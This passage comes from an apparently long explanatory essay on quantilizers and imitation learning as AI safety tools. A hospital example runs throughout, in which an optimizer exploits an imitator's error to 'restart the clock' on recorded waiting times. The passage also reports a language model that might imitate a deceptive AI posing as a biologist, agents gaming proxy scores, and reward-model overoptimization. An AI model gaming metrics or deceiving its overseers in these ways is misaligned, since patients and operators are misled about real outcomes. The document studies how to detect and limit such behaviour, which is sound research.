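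Rare-behaviour forecasts have the same limit. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure after release, using the highest probability of a bad behaviour observed so far as a warning. For an imitator, the tester could calculate M for clock-restarting in each new situation before the system acts. This would detect a known behaviour becoming more likely, but would miss behaviours nobody has identified.

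As in the earlier example of editing the arrivals log, a group that is too broad can hide an error that the draws contain. Suppose managers also reopen records for a legitimate reason, such as a transfer between departments, in 0.5% of decisions, while the imitator gives this a probability of only 0.2%. For "closes and reopens records" as a whole, the imitator's probability is 0.5% and the human frequency is 0.51%. These nearly match, so the test misses a thirtyfold error in the probability of reopening records for other reasons, which is 0.3% for the imitator and 0.01% for humans.

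Splitting the plans too finely can also hide the problem. If there are 30 ways to restart the clock, and the imitator gives each a probability of 0.0001, at least 27 of them would have no human examples in 30,000 decisions. The 3/n rule would then put the ratio for each of those at 1 or more, which would prove nothing. The tester could group plans by their effect on patients, at more than one level of detail.

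Some differences may not show in the plan. Jermyn worries that a language model asked to imitate an exceptional biologist might instead imitate a deceptive AI posing as one. If the AI poses well, its first plan will look like the biologist's, and any sensible grouping will put the two plans in the same group.

### What a failed search shows

If the search finds clock-restarting plans, anyone can check the result by drawing more plans and counting more human decisions, regardless of how the tester found the behaviour. If the search finds nothing, the imitator may have no serious errors or the tester may have looked in the wrong places, so how much the result shows depends entirely on how good the search was.

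Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that the imitator has an error the optimizer could exploit. The search finds such an error 60% of the time if there is one, and reports a false one 1% of the time after fresh counting. If the test reports an error, the probability that there is one rises to 98%:

0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.98.

If it reports nothing, the probability falls only to 29%:

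0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.29.

A search that found 95% of such errors would bring it down to about 5%. So when a search finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret without an estimate of how often the search would find an error if there were one.

A rehearsal with planted errors can supply one. If the search finds all 20 errors planted in a test imitator, its miss rate is below 14% with 95% confidence. Starting from the same 50% chance of an exploitable error, a null result then lowers that chance to at most 12%. This holds only if real errors are no harder to find than planted ones. They probably are harder, because a tester can plant only the kinds of error that someone has thought of.

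A null result can also stop holding as soon as the operators lower q or change U, whereas clock-restarting remains a fault in that imitator whatever they do next.

### When people are the problem

Suppose managers really restarted the clock in 3 decisions out of 1,000. An imitator that gave this a probability of 0.003 would be exactly right, so the ratio would be 1 and the imitator would pass the test. The quantilizer would still restart the clock 30% of the time. Faithful imitation makes a quantilizer safe only if people's rare actions are also safe, or are rare enough that making them 100 times as common is acceptable.

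Carey states this as a separate requirement on the human data. Demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the hidden harm of people's actions, meaning the harm that U leaves out, averages no more than k. By the earlier bound, the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is then at most r × k ÷ q. The optimizer-targeted test concerns r but doesn't measure k, which depends on who made the decisions and what U omits. Cohen and colleagues similarly assume that the people in their theory avoid particular bad outcomes, but not that they behave well in every sense.

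A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expected the factor 1/q, the purely statistical effect of selecting harder, to matter fairly little compared with the danger that the training distribution isn't safe to begin with. The same objection applies to r, because making the imitator more faithful won't help much if people's own rare actions are disastrous.

The objection holds for cases like the one just described, where people restart the clock in 3 decisions out of 1,000. It doesn't hold for the worked test, where people did so once in 10,000 decisions and the imitator's error accounted for nearly all of the quantilizer's 30%. A designer has to establish both that the demonstrators are safe and that the imitator doesn't add harmful behaviour, because neither makes up for the lack of the other.

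Jermyn's argument involves both conditions. Selecting harder makes the model imitate more capable people, who can do more damage. For example, an exceptional biologist might invent something very useful that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. This risk exists even with perfect imitation. Selecting harder also makes the model more likely to make an imitation error by imitating something that isn't a person, such as the deceptive AI. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer has little advantage over the model it is built on, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. The same commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that don't start from human behaviour at all. Quantilizers are meant to be safer than those systems when the human distribution is safe and light selection is enough.

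The human records from the worked test allow a partial check on the demonstrators. Quantilizing a perfect imitator amounts to picking at random from the top hundredth of human decisions. In a set of 30,000, that is 300 decisions, few enough to read. If 60 of them are harmful, about 20% of picks would lead to harm even with a perfect imitator. If none are, the rate is probably below 1%.

A disaster that people cause once in 10 million decisions would probably not show up in the 300 decisions, or even in the full 30,000, where the chance of finding one is 0.3%. But if such a disaster does a billion units of harm, it adds 100 units to the average harm of a human decision and up to 10,000 units to that of a decision by the quantilizer. Another commenter on the post said that the guarantee disappears unless there is a ceiling on each action's hidden harm. Jermyn agreed and was sceptical that useful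 ceilings exist. Strictly, Taylor's bound needs only a finite average, but without a ceiling no practical number of records can show what that average is.

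## What to change when an imitator fails

In the worked test, the hospital group's imitator gave clock-restarting a probability of 0.003, about 30 times its human frequency, and the quantilizer chose it 30% of the time. The group could retrain the imitator on the errors found or weaken the optimizer. It could also train on only the best human decisions, or switch to an imitator designed never to give an action more probability than people do.

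### Retraining on the errors found

Reward models are easy to correct because they learn from comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues could mark each bad answer they found as worse than an ordinary one, without human labelling. But an imitator learns from records of what people did, so adding a clock-restarting plan to the records would make such plans more probable. Adding more human decisions from busy weeks would help slowly, because removing the whole error lowers the average loss by only 0.0026 nats.

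The group therefore has to act on the probability directly. It could train a classifier to recognize clock restarts and discard 29 out of every 30, which would cut the imitator's probability to 0.0001 and the quantilizer's rate to 1%. Yan and colleagues corrected their simulated crash rate similarly. Since clock-restarting is harmful, the group might as well discard every instance. But a filter only stops behaviours that someone has named, so the group could also retrain the network, for example by penalizing any probability it gives to the plans found, in the hope that it will avoid similar behaviours that the search missed.

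After retraining, a test on only the old cases can miss failures that remain. Suppose there are 30 ways to restart the clock, each with a probability of 0.0001, and the search found 20 of them. Retraining removes those 20, so the imitator passes on all the old cases. The other ten still have a total probability of 0.001, and the quantilizer chooses one of them 10% of the time.

Something similar happened in the board game Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to defend KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, against a known trick in which the adversary gets it to build a ring of stones that it then fails to protect. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an adversary to beat the program and training the program to beat the adversary. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. But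 a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, beat it 81% of the time at a moderate search setting. It had found another version of the ring trick, though people see little difference between the versions and find them equally easy to defend against.

The evidence from reward models is more encouraging. Bukharin and colleagues ran a fresh search against each retrained model, and the search stopped succeeding after two rounds of retraining. Adding more than about 1,000 of the answers they found made the final results worse, possibly because the answers were too alike. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of optimizing a small language model, collecting judgments of its new answers from a larger "gold" model, and retraining the reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round,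 but the gains faded after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design they tried. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable than continuing with the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

The Go result is probably too pessimistic for quantilizers. An adversary in Go can train until it finds a position that the program almost never meets. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make a behaviour at most 100 times as likely as the imitator does, so retraining has to remove only the larger errors. A system trained by reinforcement learning with a large KL budget can exploit far smaller errors, so the Go result is more relevant to it.

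Like the first test, the retest needs new draws and new human decisions, and its search shouldn't start from the old findings. The human decisions are the main expense. Wolf and colleagues could get each round's judgments from a model, whereas each round for the hospital might take another 30,000 decisions by managers. The group should also compare the old and new imitators' losses on the same held-out decisions, in case the correction has made the imitator worse elsewhere.

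### Weakening the optimizer

Raising q requires no retraining. If the quantilizer picks from the top tenth of the imitator's plans instead of the top hundredth, it restarts the clock 0.003/0.1 = 3% of the time instead of 0.003/0.01 = 30%. Lowering N has nearly the same effect in best-of-N, where the rate falls from 26% at N = 100 to 3% at N = 10.

Raising q lowers the expected utility. If the utilities of a set of plans follow a bell curve, the top hundredth average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean and the top tenth average 1.75, so raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 gives up about a third of the improvement over the mean. But some of that lost utility may have been false. For example, honest plans might take 5 minutes off the wait on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, while restarting the clock would take 40 minutes off the recorded wait and nothing off the real one.

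| Imitator | q | Restarts the clock | Recorded minutes saved | Real minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.01 | 30% | 25.2 | 13.2 |
| Faulty | 0.1 | 3% | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| Faulty | 0.3 | 1% | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Corrected | 0.01 | 1% | 18.6 | 18.2 |

Moving from the first row to the second reduces the recorded saving by 10.6 minutes but leaves the real saving unchanged, because the quantilizer had been restarting the clock in 30% of its decisions. To bring restarts down to 1%, the group has to raise q to 0.3, which cuts the real saving to 10.7 minutes. A corrected imitator has the same rate of restarts and saves 18.2 real minutes.

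Weakening the optimizer by raising q leaves the overweighting ratio at 30 but reduces the harm from every behaviour already above the cut-off, including those nobody has found. However, a higher q lowers the cut-off and lets in plans that used to rank too low. With q = 0.1, for example, the quantilizer would send walk-in patients to a neighbouring hospital 2% of the time, because those plans had a probability of 0.002 and ranked just below the top hundredth. The tester can check for these without drawing more plans, by reading the top 10,000 of the original 100,000 instead of the top 1,000.

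### Selecting human decisions before training

The group could also rank the human decisions by U, train an imitator on the top hundredth and run it without further selection. If all three of the clock restarts in 30,000 decisions rank in the top 300, a perfect imitator of those 300 restarts the clock 1% of the time. If an imperfect imitator wrongly assigns an extra 0.003 probability to restarting the clock, it does so 0.3 percentage points more often, instead of the 30 points that could result if an optimizer then selected its actions for high U.

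Selecting demonstrations before training leaves the imitator with much less data. If misplaced probability is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, training on a hundredth of them makes it 100 times larger, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have multiplied it by the same factor. Selecting first still has an advantage in this case, because the misplaced probability can fall on harmless plans as easily as on harmful ones, whereas a quantilizer keeps only the part that scores well. If the error instead shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, it becomes only ten times larger.

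Carey tested this method on three simulated games, each with a proxy score that differed from the true one.

| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy score | What the optimizer did | Demonstrations left at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | 9 |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 38 |
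| Video Pinball | 380 | Points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring | 4 |

Carey trained quantilizers on the top fraction q of the demonstrations, with q set to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 and five runs of each. The paper's methods section gives a narrower range for q, from 0.125 to 0.5. Carey also trained a plain imitator on all the demonstrations and an optimizer on the proxy score alone. The quantilizers had better true scores than the optimizer in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Carey's abstract says quantilization outperformed the baselines, which is true for the optimizers but not for plain imitation.

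Carey attributes the success in Hopper to the demonstrations, since people who leaned further forward also tended to have better true scores. Hopper also had by far the most data, and three games are too few to separate the two explanations. Four playthroughs of pinball, even with thousands of frames in each, show very little of the variety in how people play. The Hopper agents averaged the movements their networks predicted instead of sampling one, so they didn't follow the probabilities that Taylor's bound is about.

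These experiments compare ways of using human data. They don't show what an optimizer would find in an imitator, because Carey ranked real demonstrations and didn't search the networks' own output for high scores.

Retesting takes far fewer samples under this method. The trained network is the whole system, so the probability it assigns to restarting the clock is the rate at which it will do so. About 300 draws with no restarts would show that the rate is below 1%, compared with 30,000 for an imitator that feeds a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But the training set shrinks with q, so the group would need 30,000 recorded decisions to train on 300.

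### Taking the lowest plausible probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of each action a person might take. It starts with a large collection of models of the person, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights as it observes what the person does. At each step it considers only the leading models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer sets. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any leading model gives. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

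With three leading models and invented figures, it works like this:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lane for minor injuries | 0.6000 | 0.5000 | 0.5500 | 0.5000 |
| New rota | 0.3970 | 0.4998 | 0.4499 | 0.3970 |
| Restart the clock | 0.0030 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Ask the manager | – | – | – | 0.1029 |

Model A is as wrong about clock-restarting as the hospital's imitator, but its error has no effect because Model C gives a lower figure.

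Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, whose experiment produced the silent teacher, recommend this imitator as the base for KL-regularized optimization. Their proof takes two lines. Write L(a) for the lowest probability, and suppose that the true human distribution H is one of the leading models. Then, for any optimizer P,

L(a) ≤ H(a) for every action, because H is among the models in the minimum;

KL(P, L) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a)/L(a)) ≥ Σ P(a) × ln(P(a)/H(a)) = KL(P, H).

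An optimizer within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person, which an ordinary imitator can't guarantee. The first line also makes r at most 1 for every action, as quantilizers require. If people never take an action, L is zero for it, so the optimizer can't choose it.

Since the probabilities in L add up to less than 1, an optimizer that always acts can't get arbitrarily close to L. In the table, the smallest possible divergence is −ln 0.8971, or about 0.11 nats. If the leading models disagree completely, the minimum is infinite. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer ask for help as well.

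The guarantee depends on the true human distribution being in the collection and staying among the leading models. If its prior weight is w, it stays among them throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to w/100 makes that probability at least 99%, but nobody knows w for a real person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that it will often be infeasible to include the true distribution, because any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They suspect a close approximation would be enough, but haven't proved it.

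They also bound the requests for help. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, then

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

A finite sum means requests become rarer, though they may never stop. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of cubes would be about 2.6, but the imitator would still make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps. The bound is also very loose. In a toy example, an imitator with 531,441 possible models and α set to 10^−14 learned to pick restaurants for three fussy clients. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. If all the models started with equal weight, the bound for this example is about 2 × 10^50, which would allow a request at every step for longer than anyone could run the system.

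Nobody can build the full version, because it has to weigh every model in a vast collection, such as all computer programs that could describe a person. A substitute is to train a handful of networks and take the lowest probability among them. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step forward, but they hesitate to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. If five networks learn from the same records and all give clock-restarting a probability of 0.003, taking the lowest changes nothing. Long plans are also a problem, because with a 1% chance of a request at each token, only 0.7% of 500-token plans would finish without one.

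*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that runs on existing models. It assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability each model gives it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. With s = 2 and R = 4, the method applied to the three models above would restart the clock about 0.016% of the time, compared with 0.11% for a model picked at random, and would almost never abstain.

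Kalai, Kalai and Zamir tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. With R = 4, the method never returned such a picture and never abstained, though with only 30 prompts, the true rate of either could be as high as 12%. Long texts are harder because even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same text, and the method then nearly always abstains. The method's safety is also guaranteed only relative to the safest models, not relative to people.

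To retest either kind of substitute, the group would search the combined system, since the optimizer now receives that system's output rather than any single network's. The group would also have to measure how often the system asks for help or abstains, because a system that always abstains would pass every test for overweighting.

### Covering rare good actions

Other researchers are changing imitators in the opposite direction. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (December 2025), Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues want an imitator that later optimization can improve. They require it to give every action at least γ times its human probability, with γ as large as possible. This guards against underweighting, the error that Chen and colleagues' coverage profile measures.

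In a simple setting with a fixed list of actions, plain imitation copies the observed frequencies, so an action missing from the demonstrations gets a probability of zero and no amount of sampling will produce it. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead average over all the human distributions that could have produced the data. If people took an action k times in n demonstrations, and there are A possible actions, the average is

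(k + 1)/(n + A).

They mix a small share of this with plain imitation. For robots, they train many predictors on resampled demonstrations and add noise to the training actions wherever the predictors disagree. This makes the imitator more varied only where the data leaves the right action unclear.

On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, best-of-N succeeded 63.4% of the time with the broadened imitator and 36.3% with a plain one. Before optimization, the two were almost equal, at 23.5% and 22.2%. After learning from ten demonstrations, a real robot arm put corn in a pot in 13 of 20 attempts with the broadened imitator and 5 of 20 with the plain one. In another simulated task, one imitator gathered practice data and the other supplied the final choices. The broadened imitator helped only when it supplied the choices, so the gain came from giving best-of-N a wider range of actions to pick from.

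A wider range also makes an imitator dangerous when the utility function is flawed. Suppose the hospital sorts plans into five kinds, and 100 recorded decisions contain none of the fifth kind. The formula gives that kind a probability of 1/105, which is multiplied by the one-fifth share that Wagenmaker and colleagues' theorem prescribes here, for a final probability of 0.0019. If the fifth kind ranks highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it 19% of the time. That is excellent if the fifth kind is posting a senior doctor at the entrance, but very bad if it is restarting the clock. The robot experiments didn't face this problem because they rewarded task success, which was what the researchers wanted.

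An imitator can meet both aims by giving every action between γ and 1 times its human probability, and with enough data any good imitator comes close to doing so. The aims conflict where data is scarce. If 300 decisions contain no example of a plan, its true frequency could be anything from zero to 1%. To be sure of covering the plan with γ = 0.1, the imitator has to give it a probability of at least 0.001, and the quantilizer may then choose it 10% of the time even if no manager ever would. The imitator can be sure of not overweighting the plan only if it gives it a probability of zero.

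Asking for help avoids the error but loses most of the benefit, because the manager will choose a rare good plan only as often as managers ordinarily do. The group could instead search a broadened imitator for high-utility plans and have someone approve the good ones. That would recover the plan to put a senior doctor at the entrance, but someone would again have to vet individual actions, which quantilizers were supposed to make unnecessary.
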